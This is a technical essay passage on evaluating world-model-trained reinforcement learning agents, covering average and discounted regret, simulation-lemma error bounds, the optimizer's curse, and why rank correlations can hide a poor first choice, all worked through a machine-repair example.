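Without discounting, the gap is also an average of losses at single decisions. *Adaptive Approximate Policy Iteration* (2020) proves a version of the performance difference lemma that measures each reward relative to the long-run average and takes its weights from the stationary distribution. In the machine example, the best average is 0.5. Running a Worn machine once before repairing it yields 0.25, which is 0.25 below that average, and leaves the machine unchanged, so the delay loses the full 0.25. The agent repeats this delay at every step, so its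 average loss is also 0.25.

The average-reward gap can also be smaller than the mean decision loss. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes an agent that can collect a single reward at any step. The reward at step $k$ is $(k-1)/k$, so waiting always increases it slightly, and an agent that doesn't discount future rewards waits forever and collects nothing. Its average reward is 0, but so is every other agent's, because a single reward averaged over an infinite run is 0. The gap is therefore 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, collecting the reward is the best action from the fourth step on, and the regret of waiting once more tends to 0.1. The mean decision loss is therefore 0.1, and the total value lost from the start is about 0.55.

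### An irreversible mistake

Suppose an agent can take a safe action, which pays 1 and leaves it in the same state, or a fatal action, which pays 0 and leads to a state where every action pays 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, repeating the safe action forever is worth 10. A faulty world model ranks the fatal action first, so the agent takes it immediately. That decision has a regret of 10. Every later decision has a regret of 0, because no action is then better than any other.

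The agent loses 10 in total value, all of it from one decision, so the running average of the decision loss after $T$ steps is $10/T$. This is 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.001 after 10,000, and it approaches 0 as the run gets longer, so the mean decision loss is 0. The average-reward gap is still 1, the largest it could be.

The average falls to zero because regret compares an action with the best that is still possible. Once the agent has ruined its prospects, the best it can still earn is nothing, so its regret is zero at every later step. A second agent that stays safe but earns 0.99 at each step where it could earn 1 has a mean decision loss of 0.01. It therefore ranks below the ruined agent on mean decision loss, even though its total value lost is only 0.1.

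Raising the discount factor does not help here because the best average reward attainable from the ruined state is 0, so the condition for the mean loss to approach the gap is not met. Replacing the lower limit with another limit would not help either, since any finite number of mistakes contributes nothing to a long-run average.

Mistakes that take an agent a long time to undo fall in between. Suppose the ruined state has an exit that works with a probability of 0.01 at each attempt, so that recovery takes 100 attempts on average, and the agent never tries it. Each step now has a regret, because trying the exit would be better. With a discount factor of 0.9, the mean decision loss is only 0.083, while the average-reward gap is 1. The loss rises to 0.909 with a discount factor of 0.999 and to 0.990 with 0.9999. A discount factor is close enough to 1 only if $1/(1-\gamma)$ is much longer than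 the recovery time. Naik and colleagues point out that nobody knows this time beforehand, because it depends on the unknown workings of the environment. *Geometry of Policy Improvement* (2017) has a related result, that discounted reward, scaled by $1-\gamma$, approaches the average reward for every fixed policy. The paper guarantees a common rate for all policies only under an extra condition that gives the process a single stationary distribution.

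Much of the theory of average reward assumes an ergodic environment, roughly one in which the agent can always return to earlier states. Hutter objects that the real world is not ergodic, giving the loss of an arm as an example. For an agent that could crash a car or destroy the equipment it controls, the mean decision loss should be reported with the total value lost, or at least the largest single regret.

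### Running averages that never settle

The lower limit matters when the running average has no ordinary limit. Suppose the regrets come in blocks, each twice as long as the one before: one step with a regret of 1, two with 0, four with 1, eight with 0, and so on. Hutter uses this sequence, with rewards in place of regrets, to show that a long-run average may not exist. The running average is 1/3 at the end of every block of zeros (1/3, 5/15, 21/63). At the end of later blocks of ones it is 5/7, then 21/31, and it approaches 2/3. The average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, and the mean decision loss is the lower limit, 1/3. An observer who stopped at the end of a late block of ones would measure about twice that.

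Faster-growing blocks make the discrepancy as large as it can be. Suppose the second block is twice as long as everything before it, the third three times as long, and so on. The running average then swings back and forth, getting ever closer to 0 and to 1. The mean decision loss is 0, even though there are arbitrarily late times at which nearly every decision so far has been wrong.

Lumbreras and colleagues use the lower limit because they want to prove that a loss is unavoidable. If the lower limit is at least some positive amount $\Delta$, then for any level below $\Delta$, the running average eventually stays above that level, so the average loss doesn't shrink to zero. The lower limit is too weak a test for the opposite claim, that a model is good enough. That claim needs the upper limit, which is the highest level that the running average approaches again and again.

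The two limits agree with probability one if the environment has finitely many states and the agent's choice depends only on the current state. They can differ if the environment or the policy depends on an ever longer past, or if someone has picked the trajectory by hand.

A finite test cannot observe either kind of limit. The mean decision loss does not depend on the first million regrets, so an agent could make a million flawless decisions and still have any mean decision loss up to the largest regret the environment allows. Estimating it therefore requires an assumption about how future regrets relate to past ones. For the machine, it is enough to assume that there are two states and that the policy does not change. Starting from Good, the expected average regret is 0.145 over the first 10 decisions and 0.177 over the first 100, and it approaches 0.181 as the number of decisions grows.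 Without such an assumption, a test may end before the errors appear, as it would in the clock environment, where a larger memory delays them.

### Equal weights, discounted weights and visits

Discounting gives the decision at step $t$ a weight of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, and these weights add up to 1. The average regret is the total value lost multiplied by $1-\gamma$. For the machine starting from Good, this average is 0.148, lower than the equally weighted 0.181, because the early steps count for more and the machine may still be Good during them. For the irreversible mistake, the discounted average is 1, while the equally weighted average is 0.

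The advantage of discounted weights is that they measure the agent's loss from where it actually starts, by the standard it was trained on. Their drawback is that they give little weight to later steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, more than half of the weight falls on the first seven steps, and only 0.5% falls after the fiftieth. Even with the 0.997 used for Dreamer 4, half of the weight falls on the first 231 steps, in a task that takes over 20,000 actions. Naik and colleagues object that this gives undue importance to the early part of a long run, and that the agent may never return to its starting states.

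Weighting each state by how often the agent visits it avoids that problem. On the agent's own run, this gives the same result as weighting all steps equally, because a state that takes up a third of the steps gets a third of the weight either way. Each regret is discounted but the average over time is not, which creates some tension. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) makes a similar point about errors in estimated values, that long-run frequencies are suitable weights for discounted values only as the discount factor approaches 1, and that otherwise discounted visits may be better. The identity of Naik and colleagues still gives the average a clear meaning, as the discounted loss of an agent that starts at a random moment partway through its run.

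Both kinds of visit-based weight are small for states that the agent seldom reaches, and it may seldom reach them because it behaves badly. Kakade and Langford give a two-state example in which a learner's growing preference for staying in one state cuts the long-run share of time spent in the other from 0.2 to as little as $10^{-7}$. A wrong decision in the neglected state then has almost no weight. But if moving there would have been better, staying put has its own regret, which counts at nearly every step. This is true even if the agent would have acted badly after the move, because action values assume the best actions later on.

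Lumbreras and colleagues say that they chose equal weights because accurate decisions matter even after rare histories, which may be critical for safety. But equal weights alone do not make rare histories count for much. If a pedestrian steps into an autonomous car's path once in a million steps, that step gets a weight of one in a million in the average over the car's own run. Rare histories can count for more when the trajectory is fixed in advance, because its probability does not enter the formula and it can consist entirely of rare histories. Equal weights then ensure that late decisions on that trajectory count as much as early ones. A disaster that occurs only once on the trajectory still has no weight in the limit.

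Kakade and Langford address rare situations more directly by letting the evaluator choose starting states that are spread more evenly than the agent's own experience. A good score under those weights need not mean a good score from the real start, but comparing the weights can limit the discrepancy. If no state has more than $c$ times as much weight in one average as in another, the first average is at most $c$ times the second. In the example of the irreversible mistake, the decisive state has a discounted weight of 0.1 and a long-run weight of zero, so no value of $c$ is large enough, and a mean decision loss of 0 does not limit the total value lost.

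## Predicting the loss from the size of the model's errors

Before deployment, nobody can calculate the total value lost, because it depends on the true environment. But developers may know roughly how wrong their world model is, and from that they can calculate the largest loss that errors of that size could cause. The calculation starts from the value error of a single policy, which is the difference between its value in the true environment and its value in the model.

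### One policy in two environments

Let an agent follow the same policy $\pi$ in the true environment and in the model. Write $V_\pi(s)$ for its true value from state $s$ and $\hat V_\pi(s)$ for its value in the model. Histories can replace states throughout. The two values satisfy two Bellman equations:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}V_\pi(s')\big], \qquad \hat V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\hat V_\pi(s')\big],$$

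where $r$ and $P$ are the true expected reward and transition probabilities, and $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ are the model's. Now subtract one equation from the other, and add and subtract $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_P\hat V_\pi(s')$, the discounted model value of the next state under the true probabilities. The result is

$$V_\pi(s)-\hat V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[b_\pi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[V_\pi(s')-\hat V_\pi(s')\big]\Big],$$

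$$b_\pi(s,a) = r-\hat r+\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}\hat V_\pi(s')-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\hat V_\pi(s')\big).$$

The quantity $b_\pi(s,a)$ is the one-step error. It measures a wrong prediction by its effect on predicted value, so a model that confuses two equally valuable next states makes no error by this measure. The equation says that the value error in a state is the one-step error there plus the discounted value error in the next state. Substituting the equation into itself again and again gives the simulation identity:

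$$V_\pi(s_0)-\hat V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,b_\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_{s,a} n_\pi(s,a)\,b_\pi(s,a).$$

Here $n_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ in the true environment. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) proves the identity in this form, with visits from the true environment and values from the model. Jamieson's lecture slides on statistical reinforcement learning give the reverse form, with visits from the model and values from the true environment.

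In the machine model with wear at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the only one-step error comes from running a Good machine. This error is $0.9\times0.4=0.36$ times the difference in value between Good and Worn. The table applies both forms of the identity to a machine that starts Good.

| Policy | True visits to Good | One-step error from model values | Model visits to Good | One-step error from true values | Value error |
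|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair when Worn (best) | 6.897 | 0.2983 | 5.525 | 0.3724 | 2.0575 |
| Never repair (model-optimal) | 1.818 | 0.2967 | 1.099 | 0.4909 | 0.5395 |

In either form, visits times one-step error equals the value error, up to rounding. With model values, the one-step error is about 0.3 for both policies. The model undervalues the best policy far more than the other because the best policy keeps returning the machine to Good, where the error occurs again.

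### From value errors to the loss

The loss compares two policies in one environment, whereas the identity compares one policy in two environments. To get from one to the other, Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, add and subtract the model values of both policies. With $\pi^\star$ for the best policy and $\hat\pi$ for the model-optimal one, this gives

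$$V_{\pi^\star}-V_{\hat\pi} = \big(V_{\pi^\star}-\hat V_{\pi^\star}\big)+\big(\hat V_{\pi^\star}-\hat V_{\hat\pi}\big)-\big(V_{\hat\pi}-\hat V_{\hat\pi}\big).$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because no policy has a higher value in the model than the model-optimal policy $\hat\pi$. Dropping it shows that the loss is at most the value error of the best policy minus that of $\hat\pi$.

For the machine, that pairwise bound is $2.0575-0.5395=1.518$. The middle bracket is −0.037 because never repairing leads repairing by 0.037 in the model. Adding this bracket to the bound gives the actual loss of 1.481. The same relation held for a single decision, where the regret was the difference between two underestimates minus the wrong action's lead in the model.

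If we know how large the two value errors can be, but not their signs, we have to allow for the worst combination, in which the model undervalues the best policy and overvalues its own choice. The usual bound therefore adds the two absolute errors, which gives 2.597 for the machine. This caution is reasonable because a search for the policy with the highest predicted value tends to select policies that the model overvalues. Ariq and Ahmad connect this tendency with the "optimizer's curse" of decision analysis.

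All these figures depend on the true probability of wear. To be usable before deployment, a bound must replace the unknown quantities with limits on them, and each replacement makes the bound larger.

### Bounds that use only the largest error

The crudest bound requires only that the model's next-state probabilities are never off by more than $\delta$ in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For the machine, this distance is 0.4. Rewards range from −0.5 to 1, so all values lie within an interval of width $1.5/(1-0.9)=15$. The model's error can therefore change the expected next value by at most $0.4 \times 15 = 6$, or 5.4 after discounting. If this error occurred at every step, it would be multiplied by the discounted number of steps, $1/(1-0.9)=10$, so any policy's value error is at most 54. Adding the errors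 of the two policies gives a bound of 108 on the loss.

No policy can lose more than 15, so a bound of 108 is uninformative. In general, the bound for one policy is $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the range of rewards, while the largest possible loss is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that range. A discount factor near 1 therefore makes the bound useless unless $\delta$ is tiny. Researchers still use such bounds. *CyberWorld* (2026), on world models for autonomous cyber defence, adds two sources of model error to get one uniform limit and then compares the two policies as above.

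Lobel and Parr call a version of this formula, with an added term for reward errors, the original simulation lemma. The lemma that Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced under that name, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, instead starts from a tolerable value error $\varepsilon$ and gives the model accuracy needed to stay within it.

Suppose an environment has $N$ states, $T$ is a horizon long enough that later rewards hardly matter, and $G$ is the largest possible discounted return over $T$ steps. By the lemma, if every expected reward and transition probability in the model is within a constant times $(\varepsilon/NTG)^2$ of its true value, then the value of every policy in the model is within $\varepsilon$ of its value in the real environment.

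To prove this, Kearns and Singh set aside the paths that use a very unlikely transition, because such paths are too rare to contribute much. On all other paths, a small absolute error in a transition probability is also a small relative error, so the product of $T$ such probabilities is still close to the path's true probability. The second part of the lemma covers average reward, for policies whose average return settles within $T$ steps.

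For the machine with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the horizon is about 50 steps, and the lemma requires an accuracy of about four parts in a billion, times the unstated constant. The uniform formula above requires the probability of wear to be accurate only to within about 0.0007. The model's value for the best policy from a Good start is off by 0.1 only when the probability of wear is off by about 0.016. The lemma's strictness did not matter for its purpose, which was to show that a learner can explore an unknown environment in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. A state counts as known after enough visits to satisfy the lemma, and the required number of visits grows as the fourth power of $NTG/\varepsilon$.

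Lobel and Parr traced much of the looseness of the uniform formula to the way it adds up probability errors. It lets the model misplace a fresh 0.4 of the probability at each step, so after three steps the model has misplaced 1.2, more than all the probability there is. They track instead how much the two distributions over states still overlap. At least a share $1-\delta$ of the overlap survives each step, so after $t$ steps at least $(1-\delta)^t$ remains. For rewards between 0 and 1, with a reward error of at most $\varepsilon_R$, this leads to

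$$|V_\pi-\hat V_\pi| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

For the machine, the new formula lowers the limit on one policy's value error from 54 to 11.7. The improvement is much smaller when the model is nearly right. If the model's wear probability were off by 0.01, the old formula would give 1.35 and the new one 1.24, while the best policy's actual value error would be about 0.06.

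No bound based on the same information can be lower than this one, because Lobel and Parr construct an environment and a model that attain it. In the environment, an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, while in the model it moves with probability $\delta$ at each step to a state where it receives no reward from then on. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.4$, the true value is 10 and the model value is 2.17. But this result applies only to the value of a single policy. Doubling the bound to cover the loss gives 23.5 for the machine, which is still more than 15, the most that any policy can lose.

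*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers an agent that compares candidates by simulating each for $H$ steps and scoring the outcome between 0 and 1. If each step has a total variation error of at most $\varepsilon$, simulation adds at most $H\varepsilon$ to the value error, capped at 1. The regret of the chosen candidate is at most twice the largest value error. With an error of 0.05 per step and perfect scoring, this bound reaches 1, the largest possible regret, after ten steps, so it no longer guarantees anything.

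Total variation is also the wrong measure for a model that predicts one exact next position. A prediction that misses by a millimetre puts all its probability on an outcome that does not occur, so its distance from the truth is 1, the same as for a miss by a kilometre. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) treats deterministic environments and measures the miss itself. With exact rewards, its bound on the value error of a policy is

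$$\frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\;\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ is the largest miss in one step. The constants $L_f$, $L_\pi$ and $L_r$ limit how strongly the next state, the policy's action and the reward respond to small changes in their inputs. The bound holds only if $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)$ is below 1, so that discounting outpaces the growth of the miss. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $L_f=L_r=1$, a policy with $L_\pi=0.1$ has a value error of at most 990 times the miss. A slightly more responsive policy with $L_\pi=0.2$ has no guarantee at all.

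### Weighting errors by visits

A uniform bound treats the worst error as if it occurred at every step. The best policy in the machine example makes only 6.9 discounted visits to Good out of a possible 10, and the policy that never repairs makes 1.8. Maity, Modak and Toso (2026), in *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes*, use a bound that takes this into account:

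$$V_{\pi^\star}-V_{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} w(s,a)\Big[e_R(s,a)+\frac{\gamma\bar R}{1-\gamma}\,e_P(s,a)\Big].$$

Here $e_R$ is the reward error, $e_P$ is twice the total variation distance, and no reward exceeds $\bar R$ in absolute value. The weight $w(s,a)$ averages the shares of discounted time that the best policy and the model-optimal policy spend on $(s,a)$ in the true environment. The average includes both policies because the model's error in valuing either one can contribute to the loss. The proof applies the simulation identity to each policy, replaces the model values in the one-step errors with their largest possible absolute value, and adds the results.

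For the machine, the two shares are 0.690 and 0.182, so the weight is 0.436 and the bound is 62.7. Subtracting 0.25 from every reward does not change any loss but brings all rewards within 0.75 of zero, which lowers the bound to 47.1. That is less than half of 108 but still far too large, mostly because the bound allows the values of Good and Worn to differ by 15, whereas the model values differ by only about 0.83. Using the actual model values gives 2.597. A developer can calculate those values, so a bound for a particular policy need not assume the full range.

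The weights are harder to obtain because they depend on how often the best policy visits each state and action in the true environment, and a developer who knew that policy would not need the model. Maity and colleagues therefore assume that no policy can spend more than a share $\kappa/d$ of its time on one state and action, where $d$ is the number of such pairs. This assumption always holds when $\kappa=d$, but then the weights give no protection. For the machine, $\kappa$ must equal $d$, because an operator who keeps repairing a Good machine spends all the time on one pair.

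A smaller $\kappa$ helps in the paper's setting, where an agent goes through a long series of deployments and a few rewards or transition probabilities may change between deployments. Most of the model then stays accurate, and no policy can spend all its time on the few parts that have changed. The learner decides separately, for each reward and each set of transition probabilities, how many past deployments still agree with recent data.

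Maity and colleagues show that if at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the entries changes each time and each deployment supplies $H$ observations, the upper limit of the long-run average loss is of order $\sqrt{\epsilon/H}$, up to logarithmic factors, when $\epsilon$ is small enough for the number of states. In simulations with 50 states and 4 actions, the method reduced the average loss by 28% compared with using one common stretch of history for the whole model, and by 65% when changes were a quarter as frequent. The proof assumes independent samples that cover every state and action, which an agent that collects data by acting may not get.

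### Errors that both policies share

Adding absolute value errors can overstate the loss when the model is wrong about both policies in the same way. Suppose another model of the machine has the right transition probabilities but puts every reward 0.2 too low. It undervalues every policy by 2, so the usual bound on the loss is 4. But it still ranks all policies correctly, so its optimal policy has zero loss.

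Ariq and Ahmad give a bound that lets such errors cancel. For two policies $\pi$ and $\mu$, choose any reference error $c(s,a)$ that does not depend on the policy. The difference between their true values then departs from the difference between their model values by at most

$$B_c=\sum_{s,a} n_\pi\,|b_\pi-c|+\sum_{s,a} n_\mu\,|b_\mu-c|+\Big|\sum_{s,a}(n_\pi-n_\mu)\,c\Big|.$$

The first two sums measure how far each policy's one-step errors are from the reference. The last term measures the difference between the two policies' discounted totals of the shared error. Setting $c=0$ gives the sum of absolute errors again, but a well-chosen $c$ can make the bound much smaller. In the model with low rewards, setting $c=0.2$ everywhere makes the first two sums zero, and the last term is also zero because every policy has the same total of discounted visits. An error that varies between states also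 cancels if its discounted total is the same under both policies.

Ariq and Ahmad claim as new the separation into shared error and difference in visits, the guarantees for ranking that follow, and their experiments. They claim no new lemma for the elementary steps, which subtract one simulation identity from another and apply the triangle inequality.

In the model with wear at 0.9, the two policies' one-step errors for running a Good machine are 0.2983 and 0.2967. Setting $c=0.2967$ there and zero elsewhere gives a bound of 1.518, which equals the difference between the two value errors, and no other $c$ gives a smaller bound. The difference in visits contributes 1.507 of this, and the difference between the one-step errors contributes only 0.011. The one-step errors are nearly equal, but their effects on the two values don't cancel because one policy runs a Good machine almost four times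 as often as the other.

A simpler version of the bound replaces the last term with the range of $c$ times the total variation distance between the two policies' shares of time, divided by $1-\gamma$. For the machine it gives 2.44 at best, barely below the usual 2.597, because the two policies take different actions in Worn and so their shares of time overlap little.

If the model values $\pi$ above $\mu$ by more than the relative bound $B_c$, then $\pi$ is truly better. In the machine example, never repairing leads by only 0.037 in the model, far less than the bound of 1.518, so the bound does not confirm that ranking. The bound also limits the loss when a developer chooses the policy with the highest model value from a list. The loss is at most the bound between the chosen policy and the truly best one on the list, however many candidates there are. Since the developer doesn't know which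 candidate is best, they have to use the largest bound between the chosen policy and any other.

Ariq and Ahmad expect cancellation to work best between successive versions of one agent, which tend to visit similar states. In their experiments, this held on one of two tasks. They expect it to work worst after long optimisation inside a fixed model, because the errors and the visits then both become less similar. Agents trained entirely in a world model undergo this kind of optimisation, so their developers should not count on a large reduction from cancellation. The developers would also need the true transition probabilities to calculate the one-step errors, or real trials to estimate the difference.

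### What the bounds imply for mean decision loss

These bounds on the total value lost also limit regret and mean decision loss. The regret of a decision is never more than the total value lost from that history onward, since the total also includes the agent's later mistakes. On the agent's own run, the mean decision loss is $1-\gamma$ times an average of these totals. So if a bound $B$ holds from every state where the agent spends its time, the mean decision loss is at most $(1-\gamma)B$.

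The agent that never repairs ends up in Worn, so the bound must be calculated from that state. The model's value for the best policy from Worn is 1.852 too low. Its value for the agent's own policy is exact, because it correctly predicts what happens while the agent keeps running a Worn machine. The pairwise bound is therefore 1.852, which limits the mean decision loss to 0.185, close to the actual 0.181. The uniform bound of 108 would allow a mean decision loss of 10.8.

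On a trajectory that the agent did not choose, the factor $1-\gamma$ no longer applies. Each regret, and therefore their average, is still at most $B$, provided that $B$ holds from every history on that trajectory. A bound weighted by visits from the agent's usual starting point does not guarantee this, because a model can be accurate wherever the agent normally goes and wrong elsewhere, such as on the trajectory of endless waiting that Lumbreras and colleagues use.

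### The largest regret over many environments

A developer may want one world model that serves many versions of an environment, such as rooms of different sizes, and tasks that nobody has yet specified. The minimax criterion of Rigter and colleagues, which seeks the smallest maximum regret, is meant for this case. They bound the regret of a whole policy with two assumptions:

- For any version of the environment and any reward function, training can find the exact optimal policy in the model.
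- The model compresses each history into an internal state that contains everything needed to predict the future. Some exact rule for how that state changes would then give every policy its true value, and the model's only fault is that it has learned the rule imperfectly.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the regret in one version of the environment is then at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the sum of two average total variation errors, one averaged over the best policy's visits inside the model and the other over the model-optimal policy's visits there. Because the mirror form of the identity uses visits inside the model, nobody has to run either policy in the true environment.

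Both policies depend on the reward function, which is still unknown when the developer collects data. Rigter and colleagues therefore replace them with an exploration policy that seeks out the largest average error in the model. Neither of the other two can meet more error than that, so for every reward function

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\times\text{average error met by the exploration policy}.$$

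The largest regret over all versions of the environment is at most the largest value of the right-hand side. A small maximum error therefore guarantees a small maximum regret, but a model with a larger maximum error than another might still have a smaller maximum regret. This means that minimising the largest error is not equivalent to minimising the largest regret, although Rigter and colleagues describe it that way.

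This bound is even looser than the uniform one. For the machine, which has a reward range of 1.5, it is 119. It is loose because it has to hold for every reward function, it counts the exploration policy twice, and one step in the proof allows twice the necessary change in expected value. The bound is below the largest possible regret only if the average error is less than $(1-\gamma)/4\gamma$. This threshold is 0.028 for a discount factor of 0.9, and 0.00075 for the 0.997 used to train Dreamer 4.

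The bound is more useful as a guide to where a model needs more data. Rigter and colleagues use it to derive WAKER, a method that collects data more often in versions of the environment where it estimates that the model's error is large. The true error is unknown, so WAKER trains several networks to predict the next state and uses their disagreement as the estimate. Networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold when this estimate replaces the true error.

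Rigter and colleagues could not measure regret directly either, because that requires knowing the best possible performance in each version. Instead, they tested each policy in 100 random versions and averaged the 10 worst results. On a task of sorting coloured blocks, the variant of WAKER that favours versions with the largest estimated errors scored 0.711, compared with 0.397 when versions were sampled uniformly and 0.240 when all data came from the most complex version. The last result fits the theory, which requires a small error in every version, not just the hardest.

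The gains were smaller for a simulated walking robot, which scored 818 against 749 for walking and 941 against 937 for standing. When the agent explored at random instead of seeking out errors, both methods scored close to zero on block sorting. Rigter and colleagues name this dependence on good exploration as a limitation. The experiments support the advice to reduce the largest errors, but they do not test the numerical bound.

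*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) also trains simulators with a minimax objective. It argues from Lobel and Parr's result that the analysis of the gap between simulator and environment is already as tight as it can be, so further progress has to come from changing what the simulator learns to minimise. That is true of bounds that use only the largest error. For the machine, however, the bound falls from 108 to 1.518 with no change to the model when it accounts for where the error lies, how often each policy reaches it and how much it changes the predicted value.

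## Measuring the loss with few real trials

Running an agent in the true environment shows how much reward it collects, but not how much it could have collected. Both measures need that second amount, the optimal value $V_\star$, which is usually unknown. An evaluator therefore has to substitute another value, and the estimated loss will be too low or too high depending on which one they use.

### Substitutes for the optimal value

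The most common substitute for the best possible policy is the best of a set of candidates, such as checkpoints saved during an agent's training. The evaluator runs every candidate in the true environment, averages each one's return (the total reward from a run), and subtracts the chosen policy's average from the highest. This can understate the loss, because the best candidate may be worse than the best possible policy. Suppose the chosen policy never repairs a Worn machine and the only other candidate repairs it half the time. From a Worn start, the chosen policy is worth 2.5 and the other is worth 3.813, so the total value lost appears to be 1.313 instead of 1.810. If no candidate ever repairs the machine, the loss appears to be zero.

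With few trials, noise can instead make the estimated regret within the set too high, because the highest of several measured averages tends to lie above the best candidate's true value.

Knowing the optimal solution avoids both errors, which is one reason to study small environments such as the machine. Partial knowledge of the solution only gives a bound on the loss. A human expert's score is a lower bound on the optimal value, so comparing an agent with the expert understates its loss. Comparing the agent with a theoretical upper bound overstates its loss. In the machine example, no reward exceeds 1, so no policy can be worth more than 10, and measured against that bound, the agent that never repairs loses 7.5 from a Worn start.

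An evaluator can also calculate the regret in a high-fidelity simulator, one more accurate than the world model under test. The estimate can then be too high or too low. The true regret of running a Worn machine is 0.181. A simulator that sets the probability of wear at 0.4 instead of 0.5 gives 0.243, and one that sets it at 0.6 gives 0.127.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, describes two more substitutes for regret, which developers use to choose training environments. PAIRED runs a second agent in the same environment and subtracts the first agent's return from the second's. The difference understates the regret unless the second agent is optimal, and is negative if the second agent does worse than the first. ACCEL needs only one agent and uses that agent's positive value loss, which is roughly the amount by which its results exceed its predictions.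 This can overstate or understate the regret. For example, an agent that never repairs a Worn machine, and correctly expects 0.25 a step, has regret but no value loss.

Trials of whole policies estimate the total value lost. To estimate the regret of a single decision, an evaluator would have to restart the environment from the same history, try each action, and act optimally afterwards. Continuing with the agent's own policy instead gives 0.477 for the Worn machine, far more than the actual regret of 0.181. Even with the right continuation, returns vary from run to run, so the evaluator would need about 145 trials of each action to reduce the standard error of the difference in mean return to half the regret.

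The mean decision loss is easier to estimate on the agent's own run, where it equals $1-\gamma$ times the average optimal value, minus the reward per step. The deployment record contains the reward per step, so only the optimal value needs a substitute. Substituting the value of the policy that repairs half the time gives an estimate of $0.1\times3.813-0.25=0.131$ for the machine, which is again too low.

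### The optimizer's curse

Real trials are expensive, so a developer may prefer to compare the candidates inside the world model and deploy the one with the highest predicted value. That prediction is likely to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that we should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate even if every estimate is right on average, because choosing the highest estimate selects for overestimated value as well as for real value.

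If three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, even though whichever option the developer picks is worth zero. The average rises to 1.54 with ten such options and 2.51 with a hundred.

The effect is weaker when the options differ in true value. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some figures that a simulation error had made too small. When the true values of the three options are spaced 1 apart, the highest estimate exceeds the chosen option's true value by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.22 in the original paper, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. When the spacing is 3, the average excess falls to 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98% of the time.

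This disappointment is different from regret. When all three options are worth zero, the disappointment is 0.85 but the regret is zero, because no other choice would have been better. At a separation of 1, a wrong choice loses 1 or 2, so the expected regret is between 0.27 and 0.54.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which moves each estimate towards the value expected before the analysis and moves noisier estimates further. This removes the disappointment if the prior expectations are sound. But if the prior expectation is the same for every option and all the estimates are equally noisy, each estimate moves the same fraction of the way towards that expectation, so the same option still comes first and the regret is unchanged.

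A world model's errors aren't independent random draws, and more simulated runs don't average them away. The model may also undervalue every candidate, including the winner. In the machine model with wear at 0.9, never repairing ranks first although the model undervalues it, because the model undervalues the better policy by more. A candidate therefore ranks higher when the model overrates it relative to the others, whether or not its own predicted value is too high.

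### Why a high correlation can hide a poor first choice

Studies that rank policies in a world model usually report how well the predicted and real results agree across all candidates. Pearson's $r$ measures how closely the predicted and real results follow a straight line. Spearman's $\rho$ applies the same calculation to their ranks. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of candidate pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. All three statistics depend on every candidate, even though the developer deploys only one.

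Suppose a model ranks 45 policies correctly, except that it puts the 20th-best first. Then 19 of the 990 pairs are in the wrong order, and $\tau$ is 0.962. If it instead puts the worst policy first and keeps the rest in order, 44 pairs are wrong and $\tau$ is still 0.911, although the regret is the largest possible.

*RACE* (2026) provides a real example, though without a world model, of a method that scores checkpoints of a robot policy without running them. On one task, the rank correlation between scores and results was 0.797, but the method did not pick the best checkpoint in any of ten repetitions, and its average regret was 0.123.

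Robotics researchers often add a second figure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). As *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) explains, a violation is a pair of policies that the world model ranks in the wrong order, weighted by the difference between their real success rates. The MMRV averages each policy's worst violation over all the policies. It is closer to regret because misordering two policies with similar real success rates adds little to it.

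It also sets a limit on the regret. If the model's first choice is wrong, then the chosen policy and the truly best one are in the wrong order, and their violation equals the regret. Both policies therefore have a worst violation at least that large. With $K$ policies,

$$\text{MMRV}\;\ge\;\frac{2\times\text{regret}}{K}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{K}{2}\times\text{MMRV}.$$

For four policies, the regret is at most twice the MMRV, which is a useful bound. The bound rises to 22.5 times the MMRV for 45 policies, so even a small MMRV allows a large regret. *RACE* reports three results with the same MMRV of 0.013 but regrets of 0.024, 0.045 and 0.123.

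### The RAVEL procedure

Ariq and Ahmad, whose relative bound lets shared errors cancel, also propose RAVEL, a procedure for choosing a policy with a limited number of real trials. RAVEL uses the world model to decide which comparisons to make first, but eliminates a policy only on evidence from the real environment.

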